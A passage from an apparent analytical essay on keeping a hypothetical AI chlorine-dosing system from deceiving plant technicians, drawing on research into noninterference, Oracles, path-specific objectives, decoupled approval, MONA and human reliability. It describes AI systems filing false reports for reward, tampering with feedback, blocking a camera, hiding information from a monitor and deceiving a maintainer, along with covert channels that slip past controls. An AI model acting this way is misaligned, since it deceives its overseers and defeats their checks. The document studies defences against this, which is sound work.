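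Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called this property noninterference. They model a system as a machine that several users send commands to. The commands change the machine's state, and each user sees some output that depends on the state, such as a screen. To check whether a sender interferes with an observer, take a sequence of commands w and delete the sender's commands, which leaves a shorter sequence p(w). The sender does not interfere if, for every possible w,

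what the observer sees after w = what the observer sees after p(w).

SRI, the research institute where they worked, credits the idea with giving military security policies a formal basis. Those policies mostly aim to keep secrets from people without clearance. At the waterworks, the worry is that an untrusted system's messages will affect what trusted people do. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider call the flow of untrusted information into trusted outputs "contamination" and treat it as the mirror image of a leak.

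Goguen and Meseguer intended their approach to cover systems with manual parts, so the observer can be a technician. If the AI system files a report and raises the chlorine dose, noninterference requires the technician's screen to look as it would have if the system had done neither. The screen then can't show the report or the chlorine reading, since the reading depends on the dose. So strict noninterference is impossible at a plant where the system controls the chlorine and technicians watch the result.

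The definition can also apply to particular commands, so engineers could use a weaker version that requires only that the system's reporting commands make no difference to technicians. This amounts to banning reports. In the earlier example of 10,000 weeks, the plant would lose 180 correct reports along with the 98 mistaken ones.

Engineers would also have to apply the test to what the technician sees, not to the offset. In the four-step breach described earlier, deleting the system's commands removes the false report but leaves the technician's command to lower the offset by 1, because the definition takes the other users' commands as given. The offset ends at −1 either way, so the system passes if the test is applied to the offset, although the technician would never have touched the analyser without the report.

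### What a bit measures

If a total ban has too many drawbacks, the plant could allow a little communication and measure it. Quantitative information flow aims to do this, usually in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. With k possible messages and no noise, the capacity is log₂ k bits per message, so a choice between "fault" and "no fault" carries at most 1 bit and a choice among eight codes carries at most 3.

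One way to interpret these numbers is to ask how much a message helps someone guess an unknown quantity X in a single try. Lecture notes from Boston University define the vulnerability V(X) as the probability of the likeliest value. After a message Y, the vulnerability V(X | Y) is the average, over the possible messages, of the probability of the likeliest value given that message. It follows that

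V(X | Y) ≤ k V(X),

because each of the k messages can add at most V(X) to the chance of a correct guess.

A small vocabulary does limit how closely the system can fit the technician's action to circumstances that only the system can see. Suppose a technician could make any of 16 adjustments, and only the system knows which would best hide an overdose today. If all 16 are equally likely to be the best one, a technician who hears nothing from the system has at most a 1/16 chance of picking it. The system can raise that chance to 1/8 with a one-bit message, which allows two codes, and to 1/2 with eight codes.

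But a system that aims for the same result every time doesn't need to choose among 16 adjustments. Capacity limits how many different responses the system can select among, but it doesn't limit how large each response is. Suppose the system sends the same one-bit message, "fault", at two plants. Technicians respond by lowering the analyser's offset by 0.1 mg/L at the first plant and by 1 mg/L at the second. If each analyser was accurate before the change and the system holds the reading at 3.5 mg/L, the water settles at 3.6 mg/L in the first plant and 4.5 mg/L in the second.

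A system can influence a technician even if its reports carry zero bits of information. For example, if it always reports a fault, a trusting technician may still act on the reports. Noninterference would detect this influence because it compares the report with silence, whereas channel capacity only compares the possible reports with each other.

In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider object to measures based on uncertainty for a related reason. They study an attacker trying to learn a secret, and argue that such measures fail when the attacker starts from assumptions that may be wrong. The same problem arises with a technician who goes from 2 per cent to 99 per cent sure that a working analyser is faulty. The technician's uncertainty falls slightly, from 0.14 bits to 0.08, but the technician now believes something false. Clarkson and colleagues therefore track how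 beliefs change. Doing this for a technician again requires knowing how people respond to a report.

### What a small vocabulary buys

Engineers can examine every message on a short list. Suppose the plant allows eight report codes and recognises five analyser conditions. A team could work through all 40 combinations in an afternoon. A free-text report of 200 characters, using 26 letters and a space, could be any of 27²⁰⁰ messages, or about 10²⁸⁶. Nearly all are gibberish, but nobody can list all the persuasive ones.

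These are the five cases for a code meaning "reads high", under two possible instructions to the technician.

| True condition of the analyser | Technician lowers the offset by 1 mg/L at once | Technician takes a grab sample first |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Now reads 1 mg/L too low | One unneeded sample |
| Reads 1 mg/L too high | Repaired | Repaired |
| Reads 1 mg/L too low | Now reads 2 mg/L too low | Technician finds the opposite error and corrects it |
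| Stuck at one value | Still stuck, at a lower value | Sample may happen to match the stuck value |
| Shows nothing | Still shows nothing | Technician finds the failure |

The table shows that a technician following the safer instruction could still pass a stuck analyser by luck. The engineers might add a second sample at a different concentration to catch this. They could never check free text this way.

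Codes also leave out most of what made the persuaders in earlier sections effective. Each code conveys a single claim and can't include an invented reviewer, a deadline or hidden instructions. The drawback is that the system can't describe an unexpected fault that has no code. An "other" code would at least get a technician to look, though it wouldn't indicate what to look for.

Even with only eight codes, the number of possible sequences grows quickly as reports accumulate. Four successive codes give 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences, and a year of weekly codes gives about 10⁴⁷. Engineers can ignore the sequences if the response to a code depends only on that code and the analyser's present condition. A computer applying fixed rules meets this requirement easily, but a technician may also be influenced by earlier codes. For example, a technician who has tested after "reads high" three weeks in a row,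 and found it true each time, may not test in the fourth week.

### Systems that only answer questions

Researchers have studied similar restrictions for "Oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed several ways of controlling an Oracle in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), and found that even this narrow kind of AI presents considerable challenges. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites them for the view that isolating an Oracle guarantees little if its aims conflict with its users'. It also points out that advice can change the outcome it is about.

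*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to work even if the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and some possible answer would persuade people to release it. One of them, the low-bandwidth Oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. The designers must be right about the list, and rewards must be "episodic", so that the Oracle tries to maximize only the reward for its next answer and gains nothing by using that answer to increase later rewards.

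Answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust any message of up to 5 bits, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit reply. They could ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't check the first half before asking for the second, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. The remedy is to check and reward each answer before asking the next question. At the waterworks, this would mean settling every fault report with a sample before the system could file another.

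They also warn against questions where an answer can make itself true, and "is the analyser faulty?" can be one of these. Suppose the system wrongly answers yes and a technician lowers the offset without testing. The analyser is now faulty, and an inspection the next day would confirm the report. If the report is true, a technician repairs the analyser and the inspection finds nothing wrong. Scoring reports by next-day inspection would therefore reward false reports and penalise true ones, so the plant would have to score them against a sample taken before anyone touched the analyser.

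Their other design, the counterfactual Oracle, removes this problem by rewarding only answers that nobody reads. Let F be the quantity in question and o the Oracle's answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from people, and an automatic system later compares it with the true value. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a score, such as −(F − o)², that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. When there is no erasure, the Oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads the answer. Its best policy is to predict what F would be if nobody saw the prediction.

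Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unpublished predictions but not for published ones, as the design intends. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company, and publishing that prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5.

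A fault-reporting version might hide one report in 20. About nine of the 180 correct reports in the running example would then go unseen, leaving those faults for the weekly comparison to find. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model that the Oracle plans with, so people need not lose any.

The original design assumes that nobody, including the Oracle, can manipulate the automatic scoring system. At the waterworks, that system would be another instrument with its own calibration and maintainers. The design also fails if the Oracle has anything else to gain. A dosing controller that earns reward for holding the reading at 3.5 may benefit from a wrong offset even if its reports earn nothing, so the plant would need a separate program to write the reports.

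### An operator behind a locked door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) restricts when a system's words can have an effect outside the room it runs in, but leaves it fairly free in what it writes. The system, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets no reward for any remaining steps. BoMAI tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, so anything it might cause outside the room would happen too late to increase that reward.

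The seal has to be very good. Cohen and colleagues suggest a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and explosives that destroy everything, including the operator, if the pressure rises. They argue that this would keep the information that escapes during an episode below a chosen number of bits.

The proof also assumes that the true environment is among those BoMAI considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Another assumption is that any accurate model in which BoMAI earns reward through events outside the room uses more memory than the true model, so that a penalty on memory will eventually rule such models out. As partial support, the paper reports that programs for larger simulated environments tended to use larger neural networks, but it acknowledges that ten such programs don't settle the matter. The result holds only in the long run,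 and the algorithm requires far too much computation to run on any real computer.

None of this prevents BoMAI from persuading the operator inside the room. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They think it is safe enough to correct such deception by trial and error, because BoMAI has no goals outside the room. They also acknowledge that the operator may leave as BoMAI's "agent", knowingly or unknowingly. For a waterworks this is most of the problem, because a technician who left with a convincing but false diagnosis would set the wrong offset, even though BoMAI had nothing to gain from it.

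### Signals through the water

An Oracle affects the world only through its answers, but the dosing system also runs a pump. Goguen and Meseguer say that users can presumably get information from outside the system being modeled, but they do not try to describe that information. A technician gets a great deal of it from the water.

The system could send roughly 4,900 bits a week at most by this route, compared with 3 for a weekly report code, if the display shows tenths and the system can move the concentration to any of the 30 values from 1.0 to 3.9 mg/L every ten minutes. Real pipes would carry far less because they mix the water. Technicians also don't read the display as a cipher, so the system could use little of this capacity. To influence them, it would need only the few patterns they respond to, such as a reading that stays flat, jumps suddenly or, as in the earlier example, no longer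 matches the grab sample.

The security term for an unintended route like this is a "covert channel". Mullins describes a way to look for covert channels in a system's specification, by requiring properties such as noninterference. As the plant can't satisfy strict noninterference, its engineers would have to limit particular kinds of behaviour. They could, for example, require the concentration to change by no more than 0.1 mg/L in ten minutes:

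G (|c′ − c| ≤ 0.1),

where c′ is the concentration ten minutes after c. A technician who sampled at 2.5 mg/L and noted the reading ten minutes later would then see a false discrepancy of at most 0.1, well inside the tolerance of 0.375. Even a delay of half an hour would not produce a large enough discrepancy to justify an adjustment on its own. But the system would need 100 minutes to raise the chlorine by 1 mg/L, which could be too slow if contaminated water entered the works. An exception for emergencies would reopen the route whenever the system could declare one.

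The timing of reports carries information too. If the system may send one of eight codes a week, or nothing, it has nine choices, or about 3.2 bits. If it can also pick any ten-minute slot, it has 8,065 choices, or about 13 bits. False reports succeed more often if the system can save them for when a technician is most trusting. Delivering reports only at a fixed hour would stop the system from choosing the hour, but it could still choose the week, and true reports would be delayed.

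| Route to the technician | What a specification can limit | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Reports use only codes from a fixed list | What each code leads the technician to do |
| Number of reports | At most four a year, for example | Each permitted report can still be false, and the limit may block a true fifth one |
| Timing | Delivery only at fixed hours | Which day or week the system chooses |
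| Silence | The system must send a status code at every fixed hour | The code may be a false "no fault found" |
| Plant behaviour | How fast the concentration changes, and a steady dose during sampling | Slow or small changes that still mislead |

Engineers can enforce the first four limits in the software that carries the reports, without predicting anything about people. The fifth takes more work, because a limit on concentration requires a model of the pump, the pipes and the incoming water. It is also the hardest to set, because a dose change made to treat the water can look the same on the display as one made only to mislead a technician, and a limit on how fast the dose can change restricts both equally. To tell them apart, engineers would have to compare the system's action and the technician's response with what each would have been under some baseline.

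## Can a specification forbid influence by its causal path?

Limits on the wording, number and timing of reports restrict true and false reports alike. Engineers could instead leave reports unrestricted and try to ensure that the AI system gains nothing by changing what a technician believes. To specify this, they have to separate the gains that pass through the technician from those that don't, which they can do with a causal diagram.

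### Drawing the path

A causal influence diagram consists of variables joined by arrows that run from each cause to what it directly affects. Some variables are decisions the AI system makes, some are rewards it tries to maximise, and the rest describe the world. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which variables a system could benefit from influencing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses them, to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

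At the waterworks, one path through the diagram is

message → technician's belief → offset → reading → reward.

Other arrows run from the true concentration to the reading and from any grab sample to the technician's belief. *Agent Incentives* analyzes one decision at a time, so we treat the dosing rule as fixed and the message as the only choice.

A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable X if its effect on X makes a difference to its reward. Formally, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

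E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where U is the reward, E means the expected value given what the system has observed, and U(X_d) is the reward if X took the value it would have had after d while the system's actual decision had its usual effects on everything else.

Suppose the reward is −|r − 3.5|, so the system loses reward as the reading r moves away from 3.5 mg/L. On an ordinary day, the pump can bring the reading to 3.5 whatever the offset is. The system can get the maximum reward of 0 with or without a false report, so it has no incentive to file one. But suppose the tank contains too much chlorine, and the water stays at 4.5 mg/L even with the pump off. If the analyser is accurate, the reward is −1. A false report that leads a technician to lower the offset by 1 raises the reward to 0, so the system has an incentive to influence the technician.

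The diagram is the same on both days. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram "admits" a control incentive over X exactly when a path runs from the decision through X to a reward. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for some numbers that fit the diagram, but perhaps not for the plant's actual numbers. If there is no such path, engineers can rule out the incentive without knowing any numbers.

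Rewarding the system for the true concentration would not remove the path, because the reading guides the dose and the dose changes the concentration. The system would then gain from accurate calibration, which is what the plant's operators want. The diagram would still admit an incentive to influence the technician, but it can't show whether that incentive favours a correct or incorrect offset.

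### Removing the gain

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes leaving the path in the world but removing it from the calculation of the reward. The designers choose a "delicate" variable Z, something that is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. They then train the system on

U(a, Z_ā),

the reward for action a if Z had the value it would have had under a default action ā. The system gets credit for everything a achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

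In the paper's example, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one, because its training calculates the reward as if the person were still standing there.

At the waterworks, the delicate variable could be the technician's belief, and the default action could be silence. The reward is then calculated using the offset that the technician would have set after hearing nothing. When the water is stuck at 4.5 mg/L, the system's reward is −1 whether or not it files a false report, so it no longer gains anything by filing one.

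The system may still exploit an error it did not cause. If the person in the example falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, the dosing system will keep the reading at 3.5 even if a technician has set the wrong offset by mistake.

A path-specific objective also removes the reward for useful reports. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested this in a small game. One player sees a number and sends a signal, and the other bets on the number. The first player usually gains if the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. With the path-specific objective, the first player learned nothing, because influencing the bet was its only way to gain reward. A dosing system trained this way would have no reason to lie about the analyser, but it would also have no reason to report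 a real fault. The plant would need to reward accurate reports separately.

To calculate the reward, engineers must also know what the technician would have believed without the message. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, although a simulation can calculate them if its assumptions hold. Engineers would therefore need to simulate the technician, and would again face the difficulty of modelling one.

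### Scoring an action the system did not take

Many AI systems learn from a supervisor's approval, and an action that corrupts the supervisor's judgement can earn approval it doesn't deserve. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes having the system choose two actions independently from the same policy. The system carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely. An action that corrupts the scores gets no special credit, because the score usually concerns a different action.

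Suppose that when the analyser is accurate, a supervisor would give silence 5 points and a false report 1 point. Filing a false report also corrupts the supervisor's judgement, which adds 10 points to some or all scores. If the system currently files a false report half the time, the average scores are:

| Method | Silence | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor scores the action taken | 5 | 11 |
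| Decoupled, and corruption adds 10 to every score | 10 | 6 |
| Decoupled, and corruption adds 10 only to the score for a false report | 5 | 6 |

When corruption raises every score equally, decoupling preserves the 4-point gap in favour of silence. Uesato and colleagues analyse this case and prove that such corruption does not change, on average, the direction in which training pushes the policy.

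Persuasion is more like the last row. When the system argues that the analyser reads high, it raises the score of "report that the analyser reads high", but not of every other action. With these numbers, the false report wins only if the system already files it more than 40 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the researchers' unproven suspicion that their method may still work when such self-promoting actions are rare.

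A test of decoupled approval used a simulated 3D room where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the feedback to the agent as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
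| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on feedback the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, and decoupling reduced tampering further. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed. The 2020 experiment used small agents, and most figures are averages over only two training runs. A neural network gave the approval rather than a person, so the experiment did not test persuasion.

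In related later work, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. In one test, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera and scored twice, while the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast using the published code.

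A dosing system trained with MONA would gain nothing from filing a hundred accurate reports to make a technician believe a false one later. It would still gain from a single message that won the overseer's approval. The 2025 paper acknowledges this, and its causal diagram shows a remaining incentive to control the current approval. If the overseer is also the technician, the system can still gain by persuading the technician, which is the most important path of influence.

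The overseer must also judge, before seeing the result, whether an action looks sensible. The researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then to decide on each loan from the summary. When they based their approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. At the waterworks, rewarding a report because the reading later returned to 3.5 would create a similar problem, since a wrong offset can also produce that reading.

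### Putting a number on influence

All of these methods change what the system gains. A specification could also limit how much the system changes the technician's actions, whatever the system gains from them. One way is to use a standard measure, total variation distance, to compare the technician's actions under the system's behaviour with their actions under a baseline. Applying this measure to maintainers is an illustration for the imaginary plant and is not taken from a published specification.

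If P(a) is the probability that the technician takes action a under the system's behaviour, and Q(a) is the probability under the baseline, the distance is

½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum covers every action the technician might take. The distance is 0 if the system makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of possible actions do not overlap. No action, or group of actions, can become more or less likely by more than this amount.

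Suppose a technician can either recalibrate an analyser or leave it alone. If the analyser is sound, a false report raises the chance of recalibration from 2 to 30 per cent, so the distance is ½(0.28 + 0.28) = 0.28. If the analyser is faulty, the technician may notice the fault without a report, so a report raises the chance from 40 to 95 per cent, and the distance is 0.55.

The true, useful report therefore has about twice as much influence as the false, harmful one. A cap of 0.6 allows both, a cap of 0.4 blocks only the true report, and a cap of 0.2 blocks both, so no cap blocks only the false report.

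The system could stay under a cap by reporting only some of the time, but this makes matters worse. With a cap of 0.1, it could file a false report in up to 36 per cent of the weeks when the analyser is sound, but a true report in only 18 per cent of the weeks when the analyser is faulty.

A cap strict enough to protect the water would almost eliminate the benefit of true reports. A weekly cap would have to be about 0.0002 to keep the expected number of extra recalibrations of a working analyser below 0.01 a year. On a faulty analyser, the same cap would let the system raise the chance of repair from 40 per cent to only 40.02 per cent.

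### The choice of baseline

The result changes if the baseline is truthful reporting instead of silence.

| Analyser | System's behaviour | Chance of recalibration | Distance from silence | Distance from truthful reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No report | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Sound | False report | 30% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faulty | No report | 40% | 0 | 0.55 |
| Faulty | True report | 95% | 0.55 | 0 |

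If the baseline is truthful reporting, a cap of 0.2 allows both kinds of honest behaviour and blocks the false report and the silence about a real fault. But whoever applies the cap must know whether the analyser is faulty in order to know what a truthful report would have been.

Other baselines avoid this problem but create different ones. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three: a trusted policy, a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes, and the variable's starting value. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues object to using the starting value because people change without being manipulated, often for the better. At the waterworks, using the technician's beliefs from yesterday as the baseline would count everything the technician had since learned from a grab sample as the system's influence. Akbulut and colleagues used their fixed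 cards as a baseline, which isolates the extra effect of the conversation. Comparing the system's reports with a standard printed notice would similarly measure the effect of the system's wording, but it would not show whether the notice itself was true.

Another option is to keep silence as the baseline but apply the cap only when the analyser is sound:

if |b| ≤ 0.1, then distance ≤ δ,

where b is the offset and δ is the cap. This blocks false reports and leaves true ones alone. The verifier can check it in the world model, because the model includes b. But people at the real plant don't know b, and finding out is the purpose of maintenance. If they always knew which analysers were sound, they would not need fault reports at all.

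The cap must also allow for honest mistakes. In the earlier example, the system mistakenly reported a fault in 1 per cent of the weeks when the analyser was sound. If each mistaken report raises the chance of recalibration by 28 percentage points, the average distance from silence over those weeks is 0.0028. If the system also fabricated 300 reports in the 9,800 sound weeks, the distance would be about 0.011. A long-run cap of 0.005 would allow the mistakes and forbid the fabrication, but only someone who could identify the sound weeks could apply it.

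A later independent audit is one way out of the circle. An auditor could test randomly chosen analysers before any technician touched them and keep the results sealed. Afterwards, the plant could use the results to compare what the technicians did when an analyser was sound with what they did when it was faulty.

The cap on its own would require accurate knowledge every time a report arrived. An audit requires it only for a sample of past cases, so the auditor can spend much longer on each test than a technician could. But the auditor discovers excessive influence only after it has happened, and the auditor's equipment and judgement also need protection from the system.

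### Deception, manipulation and mistakes

If a cap on all influence is too broad, a specification might forbid only the wrong kinds. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed a formal definition of deception, which Sahbane and colleagues restate. A system S deceives a person T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S does not believe it.

The definition infers beliefs and intentions from behaviour. T believes a claim if T acts as though it were true and would have acted differently if T had known it was false. S intends a result if S would have been content with another policy, such as an honest one, if the result had been guaranteed anyway.

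S can therefore deceive T without making a false statement. In one of the games, a player is strong 90 per cent of the time and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack only a weak player. A weak player gains 1 point for retreating and 2 points for avoiding an attack. It defends itself instead of retreating, because the opponent takes this as a sign of strength and does not attack. The same definition could cover a dosing system that raised the chlorine between a grab sample and a reading to mislead the technician.

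Manipulation has no agreed definition. Carroll and colleagues compare existing definitions by whether they refer to incentives, intent, covertness or harm. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation and think covertness is probably essential, because influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation similarly, as influence that often hides the influencer's intentions or bypasses careful thought.

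Applied to the waterworks, these definitions cover different cases from the distance measure.

| What the system does | Deception | Manipulation, if it requires intent and covertness | Distance from truthful reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only some faults so that technicians believe the other analysers are sound | Yes | Yes | Counts |
| Deliberately stays silent about the only fault | Yes | Yes | Counts |
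| Openly uses a deadline to push a doubtful technician into adjusting | No | No | Counts |
| Files a mistaken report | No | No | Counts |
| Sets off pointless alarms through badly tuned dosing | No | No | Counts only if the baseline also specifies the dosing |

Misleading truths fall under all three. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who discourages a traveller from flying by mentioning real plane crashes. Silence falls under the first two only if the system intends the result, so they don't cover a system that is silent because it failed to detect a fault. A definition of manipulation that left out intent could cover more accidents, but Carroll and colleagues worry that it would also include harmful actions a system tried once while exploring.

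A specification that forbids only deception does not remove the risk from mistaken reports, but it still allows useful ones. Sahbane and colleagues built a "shield" that checks each candidate policy for deception during training and keeps the last safe policy if the candidate fails. In the betting game, where the player had learned nothing from the path-specific objective, the shield produced the best honest policy.

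The shield needs a safe policy to start from, and it checks every possible situation, which was feasible only because the games were tiny. It also looks up whether each claim is true. In a game, the rules give the answer, but at the waterworks somebody would have to test the analyser to find out.

### Effects without incentives

A system can influence people even when it gains nothing from it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt simulated a service that recommends articles to users who grow more interested in whatever they see. A path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. They say their method is safe only if the delicate variable, here the users' preferences, is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and that stability seems hard to prove. A technician's trust in an alarm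 may not be stable, since a badly tuned pump could wear down that trust over a few weeks.

The diagram can also omit a path. The line drawn earlier for the waterworks starts with a message, but the system can also influence a technician through the dose, an alarm or a stock file. If engineers removed only the gain from messages, the system could still gain through the others. AISI's test of Mythos 5 set the task in a simulated network, so a diagram of it would probably not have included the real software maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive. Everitt and colleagues accept that their method requires knowing the causal structure. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI system may represent the world in different terms from the people who draw the diagram, which would make its planning hard to recognise.

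Even a complete diagram shows only what training rewards, and the trained system may do something else. Language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating human writing, even if no one rewards it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that MONA removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, so a model may still pursue such strategies for other reasons, such as a character its developers gave it. A cap on the change in technicians' actions would apply whatever the cause. But if engineers estimate that change from past behaviour, the estimate may not hold if the system's behaviour changes.

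## Which maintenance procedures depend least on resisting persuasion?

Restricting an AI system's messages or incentives still leaves a technician to decide whether to believe a report. The experiments on people gave no reason to expect that a technician who skips the test will resist a false report. A plant can instead properly test a larger share of reports, or limit the harm that a wrong offset can do. The waterworks procedures here are illustrations.

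### Maintenance by the calendar

Whatever the system reports, technicians can test each analyser on fixed dates and calibrate it if necessary. A false report then can't prompt a visit, but a real fault has to wait for the next scheduled one. If the fault starts at a random moment, the average wait is half the interval between visits.

Shorter intervals between visits reduce the wait but give technicians more chances to make mistakes. Suppose one visit in 1,000 leaves a working analyser with a wrong offset.

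| Interval between visits | Average wait before anyone finds a fault | Chance of at least one botched visit in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Half a week | 5% |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 1.3% |
| 13 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 0.4% |

These mistakes are accidental, so a technician may leave the reading too high or too low. An AI system seeking a wrong offset would always request one it could use.

The plant still depends on people resisting persuasion, because a manager can move the dates of visits. A system that persuades a manager to postpone visits during a busy month has much the same effect as one that doesn't report a fault. It is safer to treat the scheduled visits as a minimum, so that a report can add a visit but nothing the system sends can cancel one. The plant then needs a rule for what technicians may do on the extra visits.

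### A test that the message cannot change

One such rule is that technicians change an offset only after an independent test finds an error. Let α be the test's false-positive rate, the chance that it finds an error in a sound analyser. For any message m,

P(adjustment | analyser sound, m) ≤ α.

The message can affect whether anyone runs the test, but the result depends only on the water, the analyser and the kit. Engineers can measure α by testing analysers they know to be sound. Unlike a technician's rate of believing false reports, α does not rise when the plant installs a more persuasive system.

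The cap applies to each test, so a system that files many reports has many chances to cause an unneeded adjustment. If α is 1 per cent, a year of weekly false reports has about a 41 per cent chance of causing at least one. Requiring two positive tests would reduce this to about 0.5 per cent, but only if the tests err independently. A stricter threshold for finding an error would also lower α, but the test would miss more real faults. If it missed 5 per cent of them, 9 of the 180 correct reports in the earlier example would lead to no repair.

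The rule works only if the system can't affect the test. The system must hold the dose steady while the technician takes the sample and have no access to the file that gives the standard solution's strength. The technician must also do the test rather than type in an invented result. A kit could prevent this kind of false entry by sending its result straight to the analyser, over a link the system couldn't write to. The plant would then depend less on the technician and more on whoever prepares the kit and the standard.

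A mistake at that stage can affect several settings. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a guide written for the US nuclear regulator, Swain and Guttmann (1980) consider a technician who calibrates three safety settings with the same test equipment. They assume that the technician sets up the equipment wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and that half of these mistakes cause small errors and half large ones.

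In an example from Swain and Guttmann, a technician adjusts three settings using equipment that may be wrong. If the equipment is slightly wrong, the technician adjusts the first setting without suspicion. When the second setting also seems to need adjusting, there is a 90 per cent chance that the technician rechecks the equipment. Otherwise, the third setting will be wrong too. Large errors arouse suspicion sooner. Overall, the chance of getting all three settings wrong is about 0.05 per cent, roughly 500 times what it would be if each setting had an independent 1 per cent chance of error. Swain and Guttmann chose these probabilities by judgement, but the example shows why repeating a test with the same equipment may add little.

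### Keeping the wording from the tester

To keep the system's report from biasing the test, the plant could send it to a second person, who gives the technician only the instruction "test analyser 3". If this looks the same as an instruction for a scheduled visit, the technician won't know there was a report. The system may still persuade the person who reads the report, but that person can only order a test. After recording the result, the technician can read the full report and use its details for diagnosis.

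This takes longer and requires another person, who might be persuaded to ignore a real fault. The system still influences which analysers get tested. In the earlier example, it reported only the five that read high, which left the five that read low in service. For each reported analyser, the plant could also test an unreported one chosen at random. This would roughly double the work but eventually find the analysers that read low.

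The closest experimental evidence comes from software. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) studies AI agents that need approval before actions such as sending money or email. In some tests, the agent requested a harmful action but described a harmless one. The paper compares a display containing the agent's description with a display that trusted software generated from the requested action.

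| What the simulated approver does | Agent's description only | Trusted display with the agent's text | Trusted display without the agent's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the display with the task | 54% of attacks succeed | 3% | Not reported here |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it appears | 54% | 54% | 5% |

The trusted display therefore helped only if the approver relied on it, or if the researchers removed the agent's text. It also helped fifteen language models acting as approvers, which refused 98 per cent of harmful requests instead of 30 per cent. They refused 16 per cent of harmless requests too, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text.

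An agent that kept asking succeeded in 45 to 60 per cent of trials against a simulated approver that sometimes missed suspicious details, even when the system limited how often it could ask. Without those limits, it always succeeded. The study involved no people, and the researchers chose the simulated approvers' error rates, so these figures don't predict how often a technician would give in.

The study also differs from the waterworks in that an accurate description of the action usually revealed the harm. At the plant, "Lower the offset by 1 mg/L" could accurately describe either a repair or a dangerous mistake, so a trusted display would have to show the latest independent test result next to the proposed change.

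### Two people and one message

The plant could also require a second person to check every adjustment, for example by taking the follow-up grab samples in the EPA's method. If each technician misses a wrong offset 1 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 0.01 per cent of the time.

Swain and Guttmann call complete independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". Their handbook has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine these into one expression. If k is the second person's usual error rate, and the first person has already failed, the chance that the second also fails is

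a + (1 − a)k,

where a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. If both people have a usual error rate of 1 per cent, the results are:

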